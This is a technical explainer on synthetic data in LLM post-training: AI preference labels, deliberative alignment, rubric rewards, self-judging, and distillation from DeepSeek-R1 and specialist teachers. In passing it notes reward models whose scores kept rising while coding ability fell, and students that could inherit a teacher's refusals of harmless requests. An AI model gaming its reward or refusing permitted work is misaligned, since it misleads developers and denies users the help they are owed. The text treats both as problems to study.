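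*Tülu 3* (2024), a post-training recipe that Lambert also worked on, updated this method with newer models and used GPT-4o as the judge. Suppose the four answers to a prompt have average scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.5. The program makes the 4.5 answer the preferred one and randomly picks one of the other three as the rejected one. The resulting pair doesn't include the difference between their scores.

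The developers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as the reference. They used 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In 19,444 of the pairs, the SFT version of Tülu 3 wrote one of the answers. A trial mix that included such pairs gave better results than one in which other models wrote every answer.

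A smaller set of pairs did not require a judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to loosen one of its requirements, and the answer to the looser prompt became the rejected answer to the original. For example, if the original asks for a recipe in exactly five steps, a seven-step recipe written for the looser prompt fails that requirement.

The team also tested how many preferred answers obeyed checkable instructions of this kind. Of more than 66,000 answers that GPT-4o had ranked best, only about 26,000 passed an automatic check, so most of the "good" examples in this set broke a rule in the prompt. GPT-4o may still have ranked the answers correctly, because all four candidates could have failed. The developers kept the unchecked pairs. Training on the checked set alone added only one point on a test of instruction-following and slightly lowered the average across all tests.

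The choice of judge made little difference to the students' benchmark scores. The developers had five models label the same answers to 10,000 prompts, and the students trained on those labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. In a trial on UltraFeedback's prompts, 383,000 pairs worked no better than 64,000 from the same prompts, but adding new prompts improved the results.

They also kept the prompts from three existing preference datasets, generated new answers with newer models, and relabeled the data. Student models trained on the new versions did better, but because the answers changed too, the new labels may not be the reason.

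### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human comparisons and another on labels that PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, gave to the same pairs of answers. They then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model, by RL. Three people rated each set of outputs.

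The researchers asked PaLM 2 L about every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and averaged the results to keep the order from distorting the labels. PaLM 2 L chose the answer in the same position both times in 18% of pairs, usually the first position, and PaLM 2 XS did so in 56%.

| Human ratings | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the model before RL | 71% | 73% |
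| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the model before RL | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (64% before RL) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

Without the length adjustment, the differences for summaries and helpful replies were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Its lead on harmlessness was significant. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and much of their apparent gain disappears when Lee and colleagues estimate how raters would have judged summaries of equal length.

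The AI labels depended partly on human judgments. The researchers tried several prompts for PaLM 2 L, compared the resulting labels with 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task, and used the prompt that produced the closest agreement. A developer with no human labels would have had to choose a prompt without this check.

They also found that a reward model's agreement with people only partly predicts how useful it is. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted 74.2% of held-out human choices, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, yet the two assistants were equally good. Part of that gap is to be expected, because the held-out choices came from the same collection as the human training labels.

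Lee and colleagues tried combining human and AI labels for summaries and found no benefit. The model trained with both won 71% of comparisons with the model before RL, and the one trained with human labels alone won 74%, a difference that was not significant. But they had simply trained one reward model on both sets of labels. Later researchers chose more carefully which pairs people should label. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that sends each pair to either a person or a model, and they report better labels as a result. Lambert interprets this newer work as showing that, on broader tests that include reasoning, the best mix sends the hard cases to people and most of the rest to models. He adds that no study has established the right balance across all domains.

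Some theoretical work also supports mixing AI and human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the probability that a model prefers an answer as a biased substitute for the probability that a person would. It cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, combining many AI labels with a limited number of good human labels can recover human preferences.

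### Why developers still pay people

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model. Lee and colleagues calculated a smaller gap in 2023, with $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for a model label, partly because GPT-4 was expensive and they counted two queries per pair. Model prices have fallen since then, while the cost of human labour has stayed roughly flat.

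AI labels cost less than human labels but aren't equivalent to them, because people and models tend to make different kinds of mistakes. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise can average out across raters. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. But if a model always prefers the longer answer, asking it three times doesn't correct that bias.

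The experiments partly fit this picture. In the UltraFeedback test, GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time and with their majority 68.6% of the time, as expected if some of the disagreement came from noise in the students' judgments. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L write 16 rationales for each pair and averaged the resulting judgments, the model's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Repetition didn't fix the model's errors, although the researchers suspect that the extra rationales were of lower quality.

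People also have systematic biases. Anthropic's crowdworkers consistently rewarded evasive responses, and collecting more labels under the same instructions would not have corrected this. The rule of thumb is more useful as advice about checking labels than as a ranking. A developer can find noise by having several people label the same pair, but can find a model's bias only by comparing its labels with an outside standard.

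This is one reason human preferences remain the competitive advantage that Lambert describes. He suggests that some of the advantage may come from the data around the labels, such as the prompts real users write and the signals they give without being asked. Lambert is a well-informed outsider, and he gives no figures for what closed developers spend. His view could be right even if developers buy far fewer human labels than before and use them only where models judge badly.

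### Training on reasoning about the rules

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024, for models that reason before they answer. It turns a written safety specification into training data in three steps:

1. A model receives a user's request together with the specification. It writes out its reasoning, which cites the relevant rules, and then an answer.
2. A judge model filters these examples.
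3. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet after losing the key. Given the specification, the model might reason that the rules allow general information about locks, that nothing in the request suggests theft, and that it can therefore help. After training, it should recall and apply the rule without being given the text.

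Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both remove the written rules before fine-tuning, but Constitutional AI trains the model only on the revised answer, while deliberative alignment also includes the reasoning. The model is therefore trained to work out whether a rule applies, which should help with requests unlike any in the training data. Developers can also read the reasoning when an answer is wrong. But the model may reproduce the specification inaccurately, and OpenAI has to generate new examples and retrain the model when it changes a rule.

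The judge strongly influences what the student learns. If the judge misinterprets a rule, it removes the correct examples and keeps the ones that make the same mistake. The student is then trained only on the mistaken interpretation, with a citation that makes it look well founded.

### Rubrics and the model as its own judge

According to Lambert, developers first used AI judges to choose between two answers, then to evaluate finished models and, more recently, to grade answers during RL. For tasks that no program can check, developers have increasingly used rubrics since late 2024. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt.

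In one example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, for example) and softer principles, such as clear organisation and engaging language. A judge model checks an answer against each item, and the results combine into a reward.

The developer decides how to combine hard rules and principles into a reward. Suppose three hard rules have an invented weight of 5 each and two principles have 2 each, for a total of 19. An answer with two Egyptian artefacts breaks one hard rule and scores 14 out of 19, or 0.74, if its other items pass. A developer that treats hard rules as conditions for any reward would give it zero. The weighted sum lets a model make up for a broken rule on other items, but under the stricter method a model that rarely satisfies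 every hard rule may have little to learn from, because it gets no credit for answers that are nearly right.

Models usually write the rubrics too. In another of Lambert's examples, the prompt for science questions requires 7 to 20 items, each with a title, a description and a weight, which is negative for common mistakes. Rubrics are much more specific than a constitution. The rubric item "names exactly five artefacts" leaves almost nothing to the model's judgment, unlike the constitutional principle "choose the less harmful answer", which applies to any conversation but relies almost entirely on that judgment. Lambert reports gains from rubrics in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

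Some researchers have trained specialised judge models, but Lambert finds few of them in documented recipes. Developers already train the strongest general models heavily to judge, so training a separate judge is rarely worth the effort unless the task depends on private data.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, first by SFT and then by RL with reward models suited to that domain. The model acts as its own reward model, which required few human annotations. In Constitutional AI, people still made 135,296 judgments of helpfulness. DeepSeek's approach removes most of that work and also makes the quality of the grading depend on the model being graded.

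### When one model writes and judges

It may seem that a model can't learn anything from its own opinion, but Lee and colleagues showed that it can. In one experiment they removed the reward model and had PaLM 2 XS rate each answer directly from 1 to 10. They used the probability $P(i)$ that it gave to each rating to calculate an average,

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

and rescaled the result to serve as the reward. For helpful replies, the judge and the model at the start of training were exactly the same checkpoint. People still preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time.

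This works because judging a finished answer can be easier than writing a good one. A model that writes a clear explanation three times in ten may recognise the clear ones fairly reliably, and RL then makes clear explanations more common. The original model in this experiment also judged answers throughout training. An ordinary reward model, by contrast, learns from early answers and becomes less accurate as the student's answers change.

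Self-judging can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty, 1921 instead of 1922. It usually writes 1921, and as a judge it consistently marks 1921 as correct. When it occasionally writes 1922, it gives itself a lower score, so RL makes the correct answer even rarer. A noisier judge would sometimes reward the right date by accident. Researchers have also found that models favour their own writing, so self-judging could reinforce habits of style in the same way.

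The size of the labeling model also matters. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with human choices 78.0% of the time and PaLM 2 XS only 62.7%. But after training with the small model's labels, people preferred the new model's summaries to the original model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labels came from the large model. A weak judge can evidently be good enough for a simple task, but results on summaries of Reddit posts are little evidence of how it would do on medical advice or a long legal argument.

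Lee and colleagues kept their judge fixed, so its errors stayed the same throughout training. If a developer instead replaces the judge with the newest version of the student, the process becomes a within-run loop. Each checkpoint's judgments shape the next checkpoint, which then becomes the judge. This can happen without any model-written answers in the training set, so counting synthetic text would not detect the loop.

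Outside information can correct such errors if it covers the point the model has wrong. A person who checks the treaty's date can correct the label, and so can a rubric based on a reliable source. If the model writes the rubric from memory, the rubric will include the wrong date, 1921.

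## Published recipes: reasoning traces from stronger models

A program can check a mathematical answer against a known solution and test code by running it, so developers don't have to rely on a model to grade its own work. Developers use these checks to train a strong reasoning model by RL, then fine-tune other models on its reasoning traces. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, soon became a standard teacher.

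### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and applied RL to it without any SFT. The result was R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The training method then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

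$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the text of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format, each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

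DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no example solutions at this stage, although the pretraining data already contained plenty of worked mathematics and code. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became longer, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore used R1-Zero to start the training of a second model, R1:

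1. They sampled attempts from R1-Zero on thousands of problems and kept readable ones with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The team then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this small starter set.
2. A first round of RL rewarded correct answers again, and also rewarded the model for reasoning in a single language.
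3. The team sampled several responses per prompt from the resulting checkpoint and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, partly from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's general assistant. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on all 800,000.
4. A last round of RL mixed checkable problems with general requests, which reward models scored. The team used those reward models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model's reward kept rising while its programming got worse.

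| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | Following instructions | Chat answers a judge model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the starter set | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After the first RL round | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The model trained on the starter set scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, even though the set came from R1-Zero's correct solutions. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the set. The final R1 model still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA.

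Step 3 is a within-run loop with an outside check. Because the team restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the new model could benefit from the first RL round only through the text it was trained on. The new model still scored slightly higher on AIME than the checkpoint that wrote most of that text, probably in part because the team had removed the checkpoint's wrong answers.

### Small models trained on the same examples

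The team also fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the 800,000 examples. They did not apply RL to these models. DeepSeek named them R1-Distill, but the reasoning examples came from the checkpoint in step 3 rather than the finished R1. R1 and the small models therefore learned from the same text.

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Once DeepSeek had a strong reasoning model, the examples were also cheap to produce. Guo and colleagues estimated that creating the fine-tuning data cost $10,000, compared with $202,000 for training R1-Zero and $82,000 for R1, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base.

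To find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, the team applied more than 10,000 steps of RL directly to Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with the distilled model of the same size:

| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

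They concluded that distillation is a more economical way to improve a small model than RL, which may not match it even with enormous computing power. They added that surpassing existing models may still require stronger base models and more RL.

The comparison shows how much a small model can gain from a much larger teacher, but the training behind the two students wasn't equal, because the distilled one benefited from RL on a model about 20 times its size. RL on small models does work to some extent. Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have contained such a model's traces.

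Guo and colleagues did not apply RL to the distilled models, though they expected it to improve them substantially. Later results support that expectation. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 tests. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model averaged 42.9, while two versions of it trained further with RL, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, averaged 52.9 and 51.6. But a model that Guha and colleagues fine-tuned on better data, without RL, averaged 55.3.

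The combination helped agents even more. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to work in a computer terminal and averaged its scores on three tests. The original model scored 2.7, and RL alone raised this only to 3.6, because a model that almost never completes a task gets too few rewards to learn from. Fine-tuning on a teacher's recorded attempts raised the score to 15.1, and RL then raised it to 21.7.

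On a broader set of seven tests, a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and trained with RL on 5,000 tasks averaged 27.9, barely more than a model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, which averaged 27.4. DeepSeek's finding that small models benefit greatly from a teacher's traces has therefore held up, but fine-tuning and RL now look more like successive stages than alternatives.

### What OpenThoughts tested

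DeepSeek published a recipe but few comparisons between ways of building the data. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to make such comparisons. For each one, they changed a single step of the pipeline, built a set of 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. They averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science, and used the option with the highest average in later experiments.

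| What they varied | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| Source of programming questions | 38.8 with the best of 27 sources, 21.6 with the worst |
| Number of programming sources | 41.3 with the best two mixed, 36.4 with the best 16 |
| Filtering of mathematics answers | 41.6 with a random half of the answers, 40.0 when a GPT model checked them |
| Teacher for mathematics | 44.2 with QwQ-32B, 41.6 with R1, 30.6 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
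| Teacher for programming | 44.2 with QwQ-32B, 42.3 with R1, 29.0 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus |

The choice of questions mattered most, but whether a person or a model had written them made little difference. The best model-written source of mathematics questions led to a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, and the best human-written source led to 58.5. Selecting hard questions also helped. The researchers had a small model either rate each question's difficulty or answer it, and they kept the questions with the highest ratings or the longest answers. The best filter beat random selection by about 4 points for mathematics and 6 for programming.

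Testing one step at a time isolates the effect of each choice but can miss how the choices interact. For example, the researchers tested answer filters on R1's traces before they chose QwQ-32B as the teacher. A filter that doesn't help with one teacher's answers might help with another's.

The final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B generated 16 answers to each question, so the dataset covers only about 75,000 questions. OpenThinker3-7B, a student model fine-tuned on this dataset, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. The two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

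### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam, but QwQ-32B was the better teacher on average. In the mathematics experiment, QwQ-32B's student scored higher than R1's on the mathematics tests (71.6 against 64.8) but lower on the programming tests (10.9 against 14.9).

Raoof and colleagues found a larger reversal when they compared five teachers for agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the tests, but its student had the lowest average, 11.9. The students of GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5, two open-weight models from China, averaged 18.2 and 18.6. The researchers ranked GLM 4.7 first because they gave each test equal weight, but the difference between the top teachers is too small to mean much.

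One explanation is that a student can't easily reproduce reasoning in an unfamiliar style. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes how this happens. During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If its style differs from the teacher's, small deviations add up over a long trace until the student reaches a point unlike anything in its training data.

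Two methods use this idea to choose a teacher before generating a full dataset:

- *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher rephrase the same sample of questions in at most 100 tokens. The untrained student then assigns probabilities to these rephrasings, and the teacher whose wording is most probable on average gets the job. In the experiments, teachers that scored well on this measure also produced the best students.
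- *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) takes 200 traces from each candidate and scores how well they suit the student, with a measure called the rank-surprisal ratio. Across five students, the teachers it selected gave results close to those of the best teachers available. It did better than the other selection methods, which included picking the largest teacher.

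Fit could also explain part of the OpenThoughts result, since QwQ-32B and the student are both Qwen models. R1 might have done better with a student from another family. But a weaker teacher can also be better when both teachers come from the same developer. *Ministral 3* (2026), which covers models from the French company Mistral, found that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3 for distillation during pretraining.

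The more closely a teacher resembles the student, the less likely it may be to fill gaps in what the student can do. These selection methods are designed to raise test scores, which may not reflect those gaps.

### Why developers need the full trace

The fine-tuning examples that DeepSeek published include a problem about positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that add up to 17. $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of

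$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

and the task is to find the $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number. The trace begins by picturing each term as one step of a path, then switches to calculus and arrives at $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$. The model next writes that this looks too simple and goes back over its steps. It factorises 289, finds $n=12$, and confirms that this gives $S_{12}=145$.

The written solution after the trace contains the derivation but none of the doubts or the second check. A student trained only on the solution learns what a finished derivation looks like. The trace adds examples of when to abandon an approach and when to check a result, which the student needs for problems it can't solve on the first attempt. Including the trace also provides far more training text, since the mathematics examples in DeepSeek's set average about 6,100 tokens.

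Guha and colleagues credit this kind of distillation to the release of models whose long traces users could see, including R1, QwQ and Google's Gemini. Some closed APIs now return a summary instead of the trace. The summary may mention that the model checked its result, but it leaves out most of the steps a student model would have to learn to write.

Because models behind APIs often hid their reasoning, open-weight teachers therefore had an advantage that test scores don't measure. A developer that runs R1 or QwQ-32B itself can also sample as many attempts per question as its budget allows, and it can keep the same teacher throughout the project, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model behind an API. A slightly weaker model's complete traces may well be better training data than a stronger model's answers. This could be part of the reason GPT-5.3-Codex was such a poor teacher. If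 its recorded attempts contained its actions but not its reasoning, its student had less to learn from than GLM 4.7's did.

### How Olmo 3 used such traces

Olmo 3 fits this pattern. Its developers used two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and R1, to generate reasoning traces. They used GPT-4.1, a closed model, only to write tests, which didn't require seeing the model's reasoning.

The Python data uses the same teacher as OpenThoughts and the same limit of 16 answers per question. The main difference is that the Olmo 3 team kept only answers that passed the tests, while Guha and colleagues kept all of theirs.

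Ettinger and colleagues describe fine-tuning on traces as especially valuable for smaller models. Their 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 94.4 on MATH after this fine-tuning, 92.4 after preference training and 95.1 after RL. OpenThinker3-7B, which had no RL, scored 94.5. On this test, Olmo 3 reached almost all of its final score before RL. But scores this close to 100 leave little room for improvement, and Olmo 3 had already been trained on reasoning traces in mid-training, so harder tests could show a larger contribution from RL.

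### MAI-Thinking-1 and the claim of no outside teacher

All the answers used to fine-tune Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning came from OpenAI's o3-mini. Another group at the company, Microsoft AI, published *MAI-Thinking-1* in June 2026. The paper presents a reasoning model trained "without distillation from third-party models". The model has 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token.

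The word "third-party" matters in this claim because Microsoft AI did distill from its own models. It first used RL to train three specialist teachers, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. None of them had seen reasoning traces beforehand. According to Lambert and Timbers, Microsoft AI then fine-tuned one model on the specialists' traces to combine their abilities, and applied a final round of RL. DeepSeek did much the same in step 3 of R1's training, except that its traces came from one general checkpoint.

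The claim means that the student did not imitate text or token probabilities from R1, o3-mini or any other company's model. For pretraining, Microsoft AI goes further and says it used no text generated by language models, including its own. It also says it tried to keep AI-generated text out of the material it collected, a more cautious statement because no filter is certain to catch all such text on the web. DeepSeek, for example, says it added no synthetic data to DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining, but found many answers from OpenAI models on the web pages it had collected.

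The claim allows the use of anything the developer's own models write after pretraining. It also leaves open whether another company's model could have judged answers, written tests or generated tasks, since many people would not call those uses distillation. A reader would need information about each of these uses to know whether MAI-Thinking-1 had any outside help.

Microsoft AI argues that abilities acquired by imitation lack the "steerability and robustness" needed for long RL runs. AceReason and Skywork-OR1 are some evidence against a strong version of this argument, because a distilled model gained about ten points from RL. They don't show that such a model would keep improving over the thousands of steps that Microsoft AI's runs lasted. MAI-Thinking-1's reported 97.0% on AIME 2025 suggests that a very large model can learn to reason well without an outside teacher. But it is weak evidence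 about 7B or 32B models, for which DeepSeek found distillation much more effective.

### What checking the answers protects

To check the problem about $S_n$, a program compares the final number with 12. This keeps most wrong results out of the training data, but a trace that reaches 12 through two errors that cancel out will also pass. Checking a proof requires checking the reasoning itself, and DeepSeek excluded proofs from its RL data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

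Even the benefit of removing wrong answers is uncertain. In the OpenThoughts experiments, no filter did clearly better than keeping all the answers. This may be because teachers fail most often on hard questions, so a correctness filter leaves an easier set. A trace with a wrong result may also contain many useful steps. The researchers measured test scores, but not whether students trained on unfiltered answers repeated particular errors.

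Checking the result also doesn't preserve a variety of methods. The same problem has a short geometric solution. The terms are the lengths of the steps in a path that ends 17 units across and $n^2$ units up, and the shortest such path is a straight line of length $\sqrt{17^2+n^4}$. Suppose a teacher uses calculus in 80% of its attempts and gets 90% of those right, but uses geometry in the other 20% and gets half of those right (invented numbers). The filter then keeps 72 calculus solutions and 10 geometric ones out of every 100 attempts, so the share of geometry falls from 20% to about 12%. If a student reproduces those proportions with the same success rates, and its solutions are filtered the same way to train another model, the share falls to about 7%.

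The answer check doesn't filter for style either, unless the developer adds a separate rule. Guo and colleagues say that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". They chose this style because users found it more engaging, and they acknowledge that it may lead people to trust the model too much. A trace in either style can reach the right answer, so the check would pass both on to student models.

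Values are even harder to check against an answer key. About 178,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are general requests, and many of these, such as creative writing and role-play, have no single correct answer. The same is true of most of the chat and safety prompts that R1 answered for Olmo 3. If R1 refuses a harmless request or gives a one-sided account of a dispute, the student may learn to do the same unless a person or another model flags the response.

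## Published recipes: merging specialist models by on-policy distillation

When a developer trains one model by RL on mathematics, then on coding, then on conversation, the later stages often undo some of the earlier gains. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares this to a see-saw, because improving one skill lowers another. Developers can instead train on every kind of task at once, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that as the number of tasks grows, each gets a smaller share of every training batch, so the model learns each one less well.

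In 2026 several developers settled on the same solution. They copy one model, train each copy by RL in a single domain, and use these specialist teachers to train a general student. The student writes its own responses, and the relevant specialist's probabilities correct every token. Xiaomi's developers named the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe one training step:

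1. A program draws a batch of prompts from all the domains.
2. The student writes a response to each prompt.
3. The program sends each response to the specialist for its domain. The specialist writes nothing. It processes the response and calculates how probable each token was, given the text before it.
4. An update makes the student more likely to write tokens to which the specialist gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to write the others.

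SFT on the specialists' text would be simpler, but it wouldn't train the student to continue its own text, even when that text contains mistakes. If the student drops a minus sign halfway through a solution, MOPD uses the specialist's probabilities for the next token given that flawed solution. These may favour a word such as "wait" that begins a correction.

### Reverse and forward KL

The correction depends on a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It isn't symmetric, so it has two forms. With $p(k)$ for the student's probability of token $k$ and $q(k)$ for the teacher's, as before, they are

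$$\text{reverse KL: } D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

$$\text{forward KL: } D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q(k)\log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$$

Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Hinton's method minimises forward KL, because $-\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$ differs from it only by a term that doesn't involve the student. MOPD minimises reverse KL, averaged over the tokens of the student's own responses:

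$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}D\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q_{d}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the student's response, $y_{<t}$ the part of it before token $t$, and $q_d$ the specialist for the prompt's domain.

Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some point. The student gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the specialist gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 (all the probabilities in these examples are invented). Reverse KL is

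$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.24$$

and forward KL is about 0.32. Forward KL is higher because the student neglects the third token, which the specialist would write quite often.

Many developers don't calculate the whole sum. They use only the token $y_t$ that the student actually wrote, and score it by

$$A_t=\log q_d(y_t)-\log p(y_t)$$

In the example, the score is −0.34 for the first token, −0.69 for the second and +1.39 for the third. The average score, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is −0.24. This is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising the average score lowers the reverse KL.

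This score replaces $A_i$ in the RL method that DeepSeek used for R1, but each token has its own score and there is no need to compare attempts. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes using 32 responses per prompt in RL on reasoning tasks, but only one in its distillation stage.

The score measures agreement with the specialist, not whether the answer is right, so the student can also learn the specialist's confident mistakes. By default, Xiaomi adds a second score that depends on whether the finished response succeeded. In the seven-specialist pipeline described in *Motif 3* (2026), the developers turned such checks off during distillation. Some versions also give a token no credit for its effect on later text. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a method that treats the student's text as fixed while calculating each update, so a token gets credit only for matching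 the specialist at that point.

Reverse KL also puts little pressure on the student to keep rare options. Suppose the specialist starts a proof in the usual way 95% of the time and in an unusual way 5% of the time, while the student's probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%. The student has almost lost the unusual opening, but reverse KL is only about 0.05, compared with about 0.15 for forward KL. Forward KL would also push up the rare token's logit about 12 times as hard. If the developers score only the tokens the student writes, the unusual opening gets a high score, +3.9, but the student writes it only about once in 1,000 responses.

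Both forms have the same minimum, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly would keep the unusual proof in either case. The difference matters when training stops early or the student is too small to match everything. Reverse KL then also has an advantage, because it heavily penalises text the teacher would almost never write. That tradeoff may be good for a coding agent and bad for a model meant to suggest new ideas.

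### Four pipelines

The four best-known pipelines differ mainly in where the teachers come from.

| Model | Teachers | Their origin | Student's starting point | Place in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety; for some tasks an SFT model or the student itself | Mostly separate RL runs from the general SFT model | The general SFT model | Last of three post-training stages |
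| GLM-5 | Final checkpoints of earlier stages | The model's own SFT and RL stages | The model after its last RL stage (implied) | Last stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | The base model, with separate SFT and RL for each domain | Not named in the description of this stage | After specialist training |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists, plus the student itself where no specialist exists | Separate training for each domain; new second-round teachers start from the first-round student | The model after RL on all tasks together | After SFT and RL, in two rounds |

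GLM-5 goes through its RL stages one after another, and its developers use distillation to recover abilities that fade along the way. They take prompts from the earlier stages' training sets and train the model towards the checkpoint from each stage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". The other three pipelines train specialists separately, which avoids most of this loss. According to the same survey, DeepSeek used this method to replace an earlier stage of RL on mixed tasks.

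Xiaomi published the clearest before-and-after scores, for a model with 309 billion parameters:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

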